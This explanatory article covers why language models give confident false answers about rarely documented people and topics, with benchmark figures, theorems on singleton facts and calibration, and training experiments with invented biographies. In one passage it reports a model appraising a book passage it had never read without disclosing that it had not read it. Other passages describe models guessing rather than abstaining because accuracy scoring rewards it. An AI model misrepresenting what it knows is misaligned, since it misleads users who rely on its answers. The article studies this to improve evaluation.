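# How reliable language models are on subjects with little training data, and what their confident errors mean for safety assurance

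## What happens when a model is asked about someone it has read little about

Large language models learn from a very large body of text, and they answer questions well about subjects that many documents describe. When asked about a subject that few documents describe, such as the education or career of someone who is not famous, they often supply false details. Researchers call a plausible but false statement produced by a model a hallucination. If it is written without any sign of doubt, it is a confident error, and a reader cannot tell it from a correct answer by its wording.

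In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tested models with questions about their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, for his birthday, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three answers were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The group also asked three models for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and none of the models searched the web.

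| Source | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |
| The actual dissertation | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

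All three titles and years are wrong. GPT-4o did get the university right, and each title is plausible for a machine-learning researcher like Kalai.

In November 2025 the same group asked newer models a different obscure question, what the letters PGGB stand for (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or declined to answer.

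### How a model comes to write a false date

A language model works by next-word prediction. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. (Real systems use tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter here.) The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

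p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets these probabilities. The model processes a large body of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the words that came next in the text more probable. Post-training, the later stages, turns the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions, often by rewarding the kind of answer that human raters prefer.

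Whatever the model retains about the world is in its parameters. It has no list of people in which to look up a name. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a 2026 guide for life scientists, attributes fluent but wrong output to the program generating a likely continuation without checking it against anything.

Suppose the text so far reads "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". Similar sentences are common, so the model learns that a date almost certainly follows and how people write dates. But if the training text never gives Kalai's birthday, nothing else in it helps the model pick the right one from 365 possible dates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this with sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs, but no number of them would teach it to work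 out a pet's birthday. Models have little trouble with Einstein's birthday because many documents repeat it.

A good pretrained model should be unsure about Kalai's birthday, and it probably is, in the sense that it gives every date a low probability. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it holds with 80% confidence are right. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would spread its probability across the year, so three attempts would tend to give three different dates, as they did with DeepSeek-V3. (This is only a guess about what happened inside that model, since post-training can disturb calibration.) But each answer still gives one definite date, without showing how low its probability was. Kalai and colleagues use this situation in a proof that relates a pretrained model's errors to the share of facts that appear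 only once in its training text.

A model can avoid guessing by abstaining, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Post-training can teach models to do this. DeepSeek-V3 still gave a date each time, even though the birthday prompt gave it the option to abstain.

Most people are in Kalai's position or a worse one. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that a small fraction of facts appear very often in web text, while most appear rarely. The rarely mentioned subjects form the long tail. The survey found no agreed definition of where the tail begins, but counts rare people and things, niche expertise, small languages and thinly digitised history as part of it. It also reports that learning a rare fact takes disproportionately more data than learning a common one. A low-data subject is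 any person, thing or topic about which the training text contains little or nothing, whether because few people ever wrote about it or because it is newer than the text.

Tests that stick to well-known facts can therefore make a model look better than it is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) focuses on very rare subjects for this reason. One of its examples is the question of which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

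All the answers so far were closed-book, so the model relied on what it had learned in training. With retrieval, the system instead fetches documents, for example through a web search, and answers from them. If one of the three models had looked up Kalai's dissertation, it would probably have found the title. Retrieval helps less when the right document is not online. *Doctor Fry's test*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an example. Its author bought a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster, which had a print run of 2,000 and apparently no digital edition. After checking that leading models could not access the text, the author asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol what it thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities.

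The model found a school register online that listed Fry in the cricket team for 1869 and 1870. It then called Winterbottom's assessment "slightly generous" and attributed the supposed exaggeration to the biographer's admiration for his subject. It did not disclose at any of the reasoning levels tested that it had not seen the book. When the author repeated the question with a request for epistemic humility, the model admitted this at only one setting and mostly just softened its adjectives at the others. The author withholds what Winterbottom wrote so that the test stays usable on future models, which means readers have to take the author's word that the model's comments were wrong. The test is also only one question about one book. Even so, the model judged a passage it had never seen, which is a fault whatever the passage contains.

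### Right, wrong and abstained

A model can answer a short factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Most leaderboards use this figure, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. The table below gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows are OpenAI's figures for two 2025 models, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

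| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The two models are almost equally accurate, with o4-mini slightly ahead, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false answers. The accuracy score doesn't show this because it treats a wrong answer the same as "I don't know," so guessing a birthday gives a model a small chance of scoring a point, with no penalty if it is wrong.

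The last two rows show why any error rate needs its denominator. Depending on the choice, GPT-5-thinking-mini is wrong 26%, 54% or 33% of the time, and all three figures are correct. The last row corresponds to the definition that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted for their test of 6,000 expert-level questions:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Here *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones (accurate, but not at the level of detail requested) and *a* the number of abstentions. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The test is closed-book, and models are told to answer only if confident. In the first results, from November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting shared the top accuracy of 39%, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's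 was 81%. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave responses that matched the subject's description 38.80% of the time, but because Llama abstained more, only 30.00% of all its responses were hallucinations, compared with 58.67% of Gemma's.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a public results page, showed Claude Fable 5 with the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 65%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. When it lacked the full answer, it almost never gave a wrong one, which a model can achieve by declining nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues also combine correct and incorrect answers in one index, which adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives zero for abstentions. They concede that a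 model abstaining on every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models they first tested. To know how a model behaves, a reader needs the rates of at least two of the three outcomes, which are correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions.

### Why researchers ask for biographies

Much of the evidence on low-data subjects comes from questions about people. This is because biographical details, such as the title, university and year of Kalai's dissertation, are specific enough to be plainly right or wrong and, for most people outside public life, are scarce in the training text. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked 33 models for his own biography and marked the answers himself, since only he could check every detail without a source.

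Thirteen of the answers contained no false statements. Grok 4's contained nine and gpt-oss-20b's at least ten. The errors were close to the truth. Monperrus was born in 1981, but two models gave the year as 1978. He finished his doctorate at Rennes in 2008, but various models gave the year as 2007 or 2009, or the place as Lille or Bordeaux. One named the wrong supervisor. Others credited him with research grants and prizes he never received.

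These biographical facts cannot be derived from one another. Someone who knows that Monperrus took a doctorate at Rennes in 2008 still cannot work out his supervisor or his birthday. But the facts do follow patterns. People who finish a doctorate in 2008 are often born around 1980, and French researchers often study at French universities. These patterns narrow the possibilities but don't determine the answer, so a model that has learned them will produce a plausible biography with false details. Almost nobody except Monperrus would notice if his doctorate were dated one year early, whereas most readers would immediately notice a wrong answer about a country's capital.

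MonperrusBench is a small test, with one subject and one prompt. Its raw error counts favor short answers, because a longer response has more room for error, and the longest response was eight times the length of the shortest. A broader comparison also suggests that models have trouble with biographies in general. OpenAI tested seven of its models, including several versions of GPT-5, with web browsing switched off. All seven erred more often on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, than on two sets of questions about concepts and objects.

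### How often a model is wrong, and whether the reader can tell

All of this evidence bears on how often the model is wrong and whether someone reading a wrong answer can tell that it is wrong. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

Two models might each answer 100 questions about obscure people and get 10 wrong. If the first marks 15 answers as doubtful, including all 10 errors, and the second marks none, a careful reader has 15 answers to check from the first model and 100 from the second. Yona and colleagues argue that models have improved on short factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at separating what they know from what they don't. If so, newer models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are about as hard to spot as before. Yona and colleagues would use the word "hallucination" only for confident errors,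 because they consider a suitably hedged error a hypothesis, whereas most tests count any false answer, hedged or not.

Even a perfectly calibrated model may not help readers find its errors. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Readers need the model to express more doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In the birthday test, the researchers could see that the answers were unreliable because they asked three times and got dates that disagreed, but someone who asked once would have seen only a single date in the requested format.

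The difference matters most to people who must vouch for a system. Safety assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case presents that justification as a structured argument with its supporting evidence. A language model may be the subject of a safety case or a tool that engineers use to write one. When engineers use it as a tool, its confident errors can enter the argument as evidence.

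## Theory: why facts seen once are guessed, and why guessing survives

In the version of their argument that *Nature* published in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which has learned error-free text well will still produce false statements, at a rate that one can estimate by counting. Errors like DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays can therefore occur without false dates in the training data, although a web page with a false date might also explain them. Kalai and colleagues then argue that later training has not eliminated such errors because of the way developers score models.

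### Judging statements and writing them

The proof links writing true statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the is-it-valid problem. They show that a model must make errors when it writes if its probabilities are a poor guide to which statements are valid. The link is useful because statisticians have studied classification for decades and know a lot about when it goes wrong.

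Let X be the set of all plausible texts, divided into a set V of |V| valid texts and a set E of |E| errors. The training text comes from a probability distribution p, which gives every text in E zero probability. The model is a second distribution, p̂, over whole texts. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

Now imagine a quiz. Half of its items come from p, and the right label for them is "valid". The other half are errors picked from E with equal chances, and the right label for them is "error". A language model gives no labels, but its probabilities can supply them: count a text x as labelled "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and as labelled "error" if not. The share of wrong labels is the misclassification rate, err_iiv. The theorem is

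err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model generates texts in T and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from false texts that the model rates too highly. Each one makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. True texts that the model rates too low also lead to errors, but less directly. If δ is zero, the model assigns as much total probability to texts below the threshold as the training distribution does. Each valid text there gets at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that probability goes to errors.

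If a person's birthday never appears in the training text and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date gets the label "error". That label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the quiz, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 0.997.

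### Facts with no pattern

A real model's training data include some birthdays and omit others. To get an error rate for the whole class, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, which nothing else in the text helps to predict. In their setting, each question c has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of every other question. The training data consist of N examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". Both replies count as valid, and any other reply is an error. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c.

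The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by N. The denominator is easy to get wrong. Suppose the data hold ten examples, with Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice and those of two obscure people once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, even though half of the four people are singletons. (Kalai and colleagues blur this themselves when they illustrate the theorem with 20% of birthday facts appearing once.)

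For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 appears because each question has two valid replies. The term with N allows for chance in which examples the data include, and the 35 comes from requiring 99% certainty.

The proof uses the singleton rate to estimate how much the training data missed, a method that Alan Turing devised. A fact that appears once could easily have been missed, so if such facts make up a large share of the data, many others like them probably fell outside it. The share of singletons is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will concern something new. Training cannot have helped with those missing questions, because their correct answers have no connection with anything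 in the data. The proof can treat the answers as if they were drawn only after training had finished. No classifier then does better than a coin toss on those questions, so err_iiv is at least about half of the missing share, and multiplying by the factor of 2 gives the whole share.

So the errors in the theorem are on facts the model has never read, and the facts it has read once only indicate how many unread facts there are. In the article's supplement, Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that memorises every answer in the data, including those that occur once. On unseen questions it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with the same 99% probability its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E_c| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The lower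 bound therefore can't be raised by much.

For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and perfect calibration, the terms come out as follows.

| | N = 100 million | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| sr | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2/364 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 0.015 | 2.417 |
| δ | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 0.18 | −2.22 |

With 100 million examples, at least 18% of the model's replies are wrong dates, and the algorithm in the supplement would produce about 20%. With 1,000 examples, the bound is far below zero, so it gives no information. At this singleton rate, the bound becomes positive at around 330,000 examples. It also gives no information when sr is zero. For the capitals of countries, sr is nearly zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

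*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, proves a theorem that involves neither questions nor abstentions. In its hypothetical example, posts report that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, and half of all such posts state something that appears nowhere else. A calibrated model would then make up about half of the posts of this kind that it writes. More text would not necessarily help, because in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

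### Why pretraining keeps a model calibrated

These bounds are useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining aims to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose a model generates texts in T 60% of the time when they make up only 50% of the training distribution. We can multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the loss changes with s at the rate p̂(T) − p(T), which is 0.1 here, so a slightly smaller s gives a lower loss. This kind of improvement is available whenever δ is above zero, so a model flexible enough to make it should end up with a δ near zero.

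This is a weak requirement. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would meet it but be useless. Some evidence suggests that pretrained models also meet stronger requirements. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, made it less so. Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem covers generating text, which is different from choosing among four options.

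Calibration in these proofs means agreement with the training distribution, which is not quite the same as confidence that matches accuracy. If the training text always answers questions about birthdays and a model replies "I don't know" to all of them, the model makes no errors, but δ is 1 because its replies look nothing like the text.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem implies that this system is badly calibrated, which would be a problem for predicting text but not for an assistant. They conclude that hallucination is unavoidable only for pretrained models that have stayed calibrated. Kalai and Vempala had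 already written, despite the title of their earlier paper, that their result does not make hallucination inevitable.

Other researchers claim that it is inevitable for every model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as any computable function from inputs to outputs and assume that each input has exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates if it ever departs from the correct function, and training on more examples never cures it. Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets:

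1. List every model, at every stage of its training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
2. List every possible input as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ outputs, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ outputs, and so on down the list.

Every model is now wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each input is instead chosen to differ from the outputs of all the models listed so far, every model is wrong infinitely often.

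The proof is sound, but it constructs the ground truth so that the models fail. It shows that for any model there is some possible world in which that model errs, which may not be ours. For example, the calculator's answer of 11 to 3 + 8 is false only in a world where 3 + 8 is something else. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to models that use external knowledge such as databases or search. They still conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated from real language models, but given those concessions, the conclusion covers only models that work without external knowledge and eventually answer something beyond their training data.

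Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat the diagonal argument and add one that doesn't depend on an invented truth. No program can solve Turing's halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a model that always answers yes or no were wrong in only finitely many cases, adding a list of the right answers for those cases would produce a program that solves the problem. So the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases. They also argue that a model of finite size cannot store unlimited arbitrary facts. But both arguments assume that the model must give an answer other than "I don't know."

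*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines how much a system can answer without error if it is allowed to abstain. A system that abstains on everything makes no errors but answers nothing. Imamura's example is a formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. No program that always replies can answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes. The program could search for a proof or a refutation, but for some statements neither exists, and it has no general way to tell when to give up and abstain. This obstacle disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition only.

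Imamura notes that such a theorem concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often deployed models err. The inputs a model gets wrong can be infinite in number and still be a tiny share of what people ask. As the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) suggests, errors can be unavoidable in this sense and still be rare. The hard cases are also very different from questions on low-data subjects. Looking up a birthday takes almost no computation, and a model gets it wrong because it lacks the information.

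Das and Srivastava (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the idea that giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination. Working within Kalai and Vempala's framework, they show in *Innovation* that a model almost certainly hallucinates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. They call such a model innovating. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of statements missing from the data, an innovating model hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, which is close to 1 because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements puts most of it on false ones, and a model that concentrates on a single unseen statement has no basis for choosing a true one. On average, the false share of a model's output is at least its share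 of unseen statements multiplied by 1 − K/|U|, and more training data does not change this.

The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to new numbers. The framework also defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce, so a true statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. Das and Srivastava tried a looser setting. They trained very simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had human and AI judges decide whether each generated text could be a review. They found that the failure rate rose and fell with the rate of new texts, but left open whether modern language models behave the same way.

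Das and Srivastava disagree with Kalai and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. The new theorem doesn't rule out the database of questions and answers, because it never innovates, or the calculator, because it breaks the theorem's assumption about unseen statements. The theorem does rule out a model that reliably guesses arbitrary facts correctly, whether or not the model is calibrated. To be reliable on an obscure birthday, a model must therefore abstain or look the date up, and these are the only options Kalai and colleagues recommend.

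### Why guessing pays

Released assistants still guess, even though post-training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to accuracy scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever q is above zero. Web search does not remove this incentive, because the same scoring rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

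A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns q − L(1 − q) on average, which is above zero only if

q > L/(1 + L)

The table shows the threshold for four penalties, and the average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right and for a blind guess at a birthday. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Penalty L | Guess only if confidence exceeds | Average score at 80% confidence | Average score for a blind birthday guess |
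|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −8.97 |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has AI graders score replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a hallucination. Some human exams have avoided this problem by deducting marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

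One of their measurements shows how much a model can gain by guessing. On SimpleQA, with no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of all questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. With a prompt stating that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. An accuracy leaderboard would record the gain of almost six points but not the additional wrong answers, about 56 per hundred questions.

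This establishes the incentive, but not how much it has shaped the models. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by their scores, but they do not trace any model's guessing to a particular benchmark. The incentive also varies widely between questions. A blind guess at a birthday gains only about 0.003 points on average, while an answer that is 40% likely to be right gains 0.4. Scoring would mostly reward guesses with a fair chance of success, so it explains invented birthdays only if the habit of answering carries over from questions where guessing raises the score substantially to questions where it hardly does, which seems likely but isn't shown by the theory.

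No single penalty for wrong answers would suit every use. Making up the meaning of an acronym is usually harmless, but overstating a lift's capacity could injure people. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, and they tried this on four models.

### Invented references and other gaps

Language models are notorious for inventing references, and the singleton rate does not explain this. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, so the lower bound on how often models invent them should be close to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database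 filled from the same text. Both explanations are conjectures, and neither gives a predicted rate of invented references.

The general theorem does allow for errors of this kind, because err_iiv can also be high when a model represents something badly. A model that predicts each word from the previous two cannot tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". On an even mix of that sentence and its counterpart with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. In a more recent example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP", which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

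Facts about people fit the theorem only partly. It assumes that each answer is independent of the others, but patterns in biographical details let a model guess better than chance, which could bring its error rate below what the singleton rate implies. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts that are partly systematic. The theorem also leaves out factors that probably raise the error rate. Real training text contains errors, and users may ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them.

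The theory's largest gap concerns facts that appear only a few times. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that tend to appear more than once. The algorithm that nearly attains their bound memorises an answer after one reading, but real networks learn less efficiently. A later experiment by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once, but the theorem gives no way to predict how many mentions a network needs before it reliably recalls a date.

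## Training experiments with invented people

It is hard to count how often a particular fact appeared in a model's web training text, because the same birthday can turn up in many wordings and languages. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing people. They generate thousands of fictitious names, give each one a random birth date, university, employer and other details, turn these into short biographies and train a new model on them from scratch. Because they know exactly how often each fact appeared during training, they can measure how many mentions a model needs before it recalls a date, a number the theory could not predict.

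Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built the dataset that most later experiments adapt. Its 100,000 invented people each have six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city where they work. A program picks the first five at random and takes the sixth from the employer's headquarters, so none of them can be guessed from the person's name. Each attribute becomes one sentence, based on one of about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

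Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned their models (trained them further on a smaller, specialised set) on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. Models trained on only one biography per person could reproduce the biographies but answered almost none of the questions, however large they were and however long they had trained. Models did much better when each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order. With a single fixed text, the model tied each fact to the surrounding words instead of to the name. A model might therefore be unable to answer questions about a real person whose only biography is copied word for word across dozens of websites. Adding varied biographies of some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, also improved the answers about people with only one biography.

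This design can establish causes. Real people with more mentions also tend to have longer articles in more languages, so a comparison between famous and obscure people can't separate these effects. In these experiments, the researcher changes one thing, such as the number of mentions, so any consistent difference in recall must come from that change. But the models are small, the text is far tidier than the web, and almost none of the models go through post-training. The figures below therefore don't predict how often a product such as GPT-5 makes mistakes about real people.

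### How many people a model can remember

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured in bits how much a model can store. Recording which of two equally likely options is true takes one bit, so recording one of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.64 bits.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
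| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total per person | | 47.59 |

The city of work adds nothing, because the employer determines it. Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter if they read each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit if they read it 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold 200 million bits in the first case, enough for 4.2 million people, and half as many in the second. (Remembering which names exist takes another five or six bits per person, which lowers these figures to about 3.8 million and 1.9 million.)

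Other measurements are higher. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), using random data instead of biographies, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4. Even at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

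Lack of space therefore seems an unlikely reason for a large model not to know an obscure birthday. But even 100 readings, the lower of the two settings, is far more than facts about most people get, and these models read nothing except biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven parts of junk text to every part of useful text, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 for facts read 100 times, but only 1.3 for facts read 1,000 times. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold.

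### How many mentions a fact needs

The experiment is more realistic when the biographies are mixed with real web text, but the results are less encouraging. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, using 320,000 invented people and a model with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, the model recalled almost nothing about anyone. Its accuracy began to climb once their share passed about 30%. At a share of 20%, accuracy was still close to zero after the model had read each person's biography about 3,000 times.

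They explain this as a problem of limited space. Training favours whatever lowers the average prediction error most, and for a small model that is the patterns of ordinary web text, which appear constantly. A model stores an invented birthday only when the birthday appears often enough or the model has room to spare, so larger models can learn birthdays that appear less often. The explanation also predicts that removing some of the people at random should help, because the rest then appear more often. When this was tested, the models memorised more biographies in total.

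Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, come closest to directly counting how many times a model must be trained on a fact to learn it. They added facts about 20,000 invented people to about a billion tokens of mostly educational web text and varied how often each person appeared, from once to 256 times. Their model, with about 42 million parameters, rarely learned facts it had been trained on eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at roughly 10 exposures to 80% at roughly 100.

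This result is compatible with the 3,000 readings that produced no learning if the density of mentions matters as well as their number. Gu and colleagues spread those readings over 512 billion tokens, or about six per billion, compared with 10 to 100 per billion in Lu and Zhang's experiment. (The comparison is rough, since the number of people also differed.) A fact therefore has no fixed number of mentions at which a model learns it, and neither experiment shows where the threshold lies for a model hundreds of times larger.

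Lu and Zhang were mainly interested in a cheaper way of training that does most of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers. On web text, the 4-bit models needed 1.52 times as many readings to reach the same recall. Their average prediction error, which developers normally use to judge such methods, was only about 2% worse, so a developer who watched that figure alone would hardly notice the loss of rare facts.

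### Confident errors about people the model never read about

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a model of 44 million parameters throughout its training. They trained it on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, company and current location, all chosen independently. For each person, they reserved five of the 25 sentence templates per attribute for testing, so the model could not score well by reciting sentences from its training. Training ran for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, so each person appeared roughly 32 times.

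The group compared the model with a no-knowledge baseline, the best score possible for a model that knows how common each value is but nothing about any individual. For 200 equally common universities, such a model would give each one a probability of 1/200. Training went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned which values exist and how common they are, and reached the baseline.
2. Its score then stayed at the baseline for a long time. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people.
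3. Finally, it began to link individual people to their attributes, and its accuracy climbed from near zero.

During the plateau, the model's attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words it uses at each step, gradually shifted towards the person's name. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with the attention patterns of one that had finished this phase, the plateau disappeared. Making some people more common than others in the training data also shortened the plateau, but the model then learned about the least common people more slowly.

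Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people whom they had left out of training. When the third phase began and the model started to recall facts about the people in its training data, its predictions about the others became worse than the baseline. It now favoured particular universities, which were nearly always wrong, instead of spreading its probability over all of them. The group suggests that these confident errors may be the counterpart of the knowledge that appeared at the same time.

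The singleton theorem does not predict these errors, because almost nobody in the training data appeared only once and the training distribution never included the 16,000 strangers. A model can match that distribution perfectly and still be overconfident about someone new. Users face a similar situation when they ask about a person absent from the training text.

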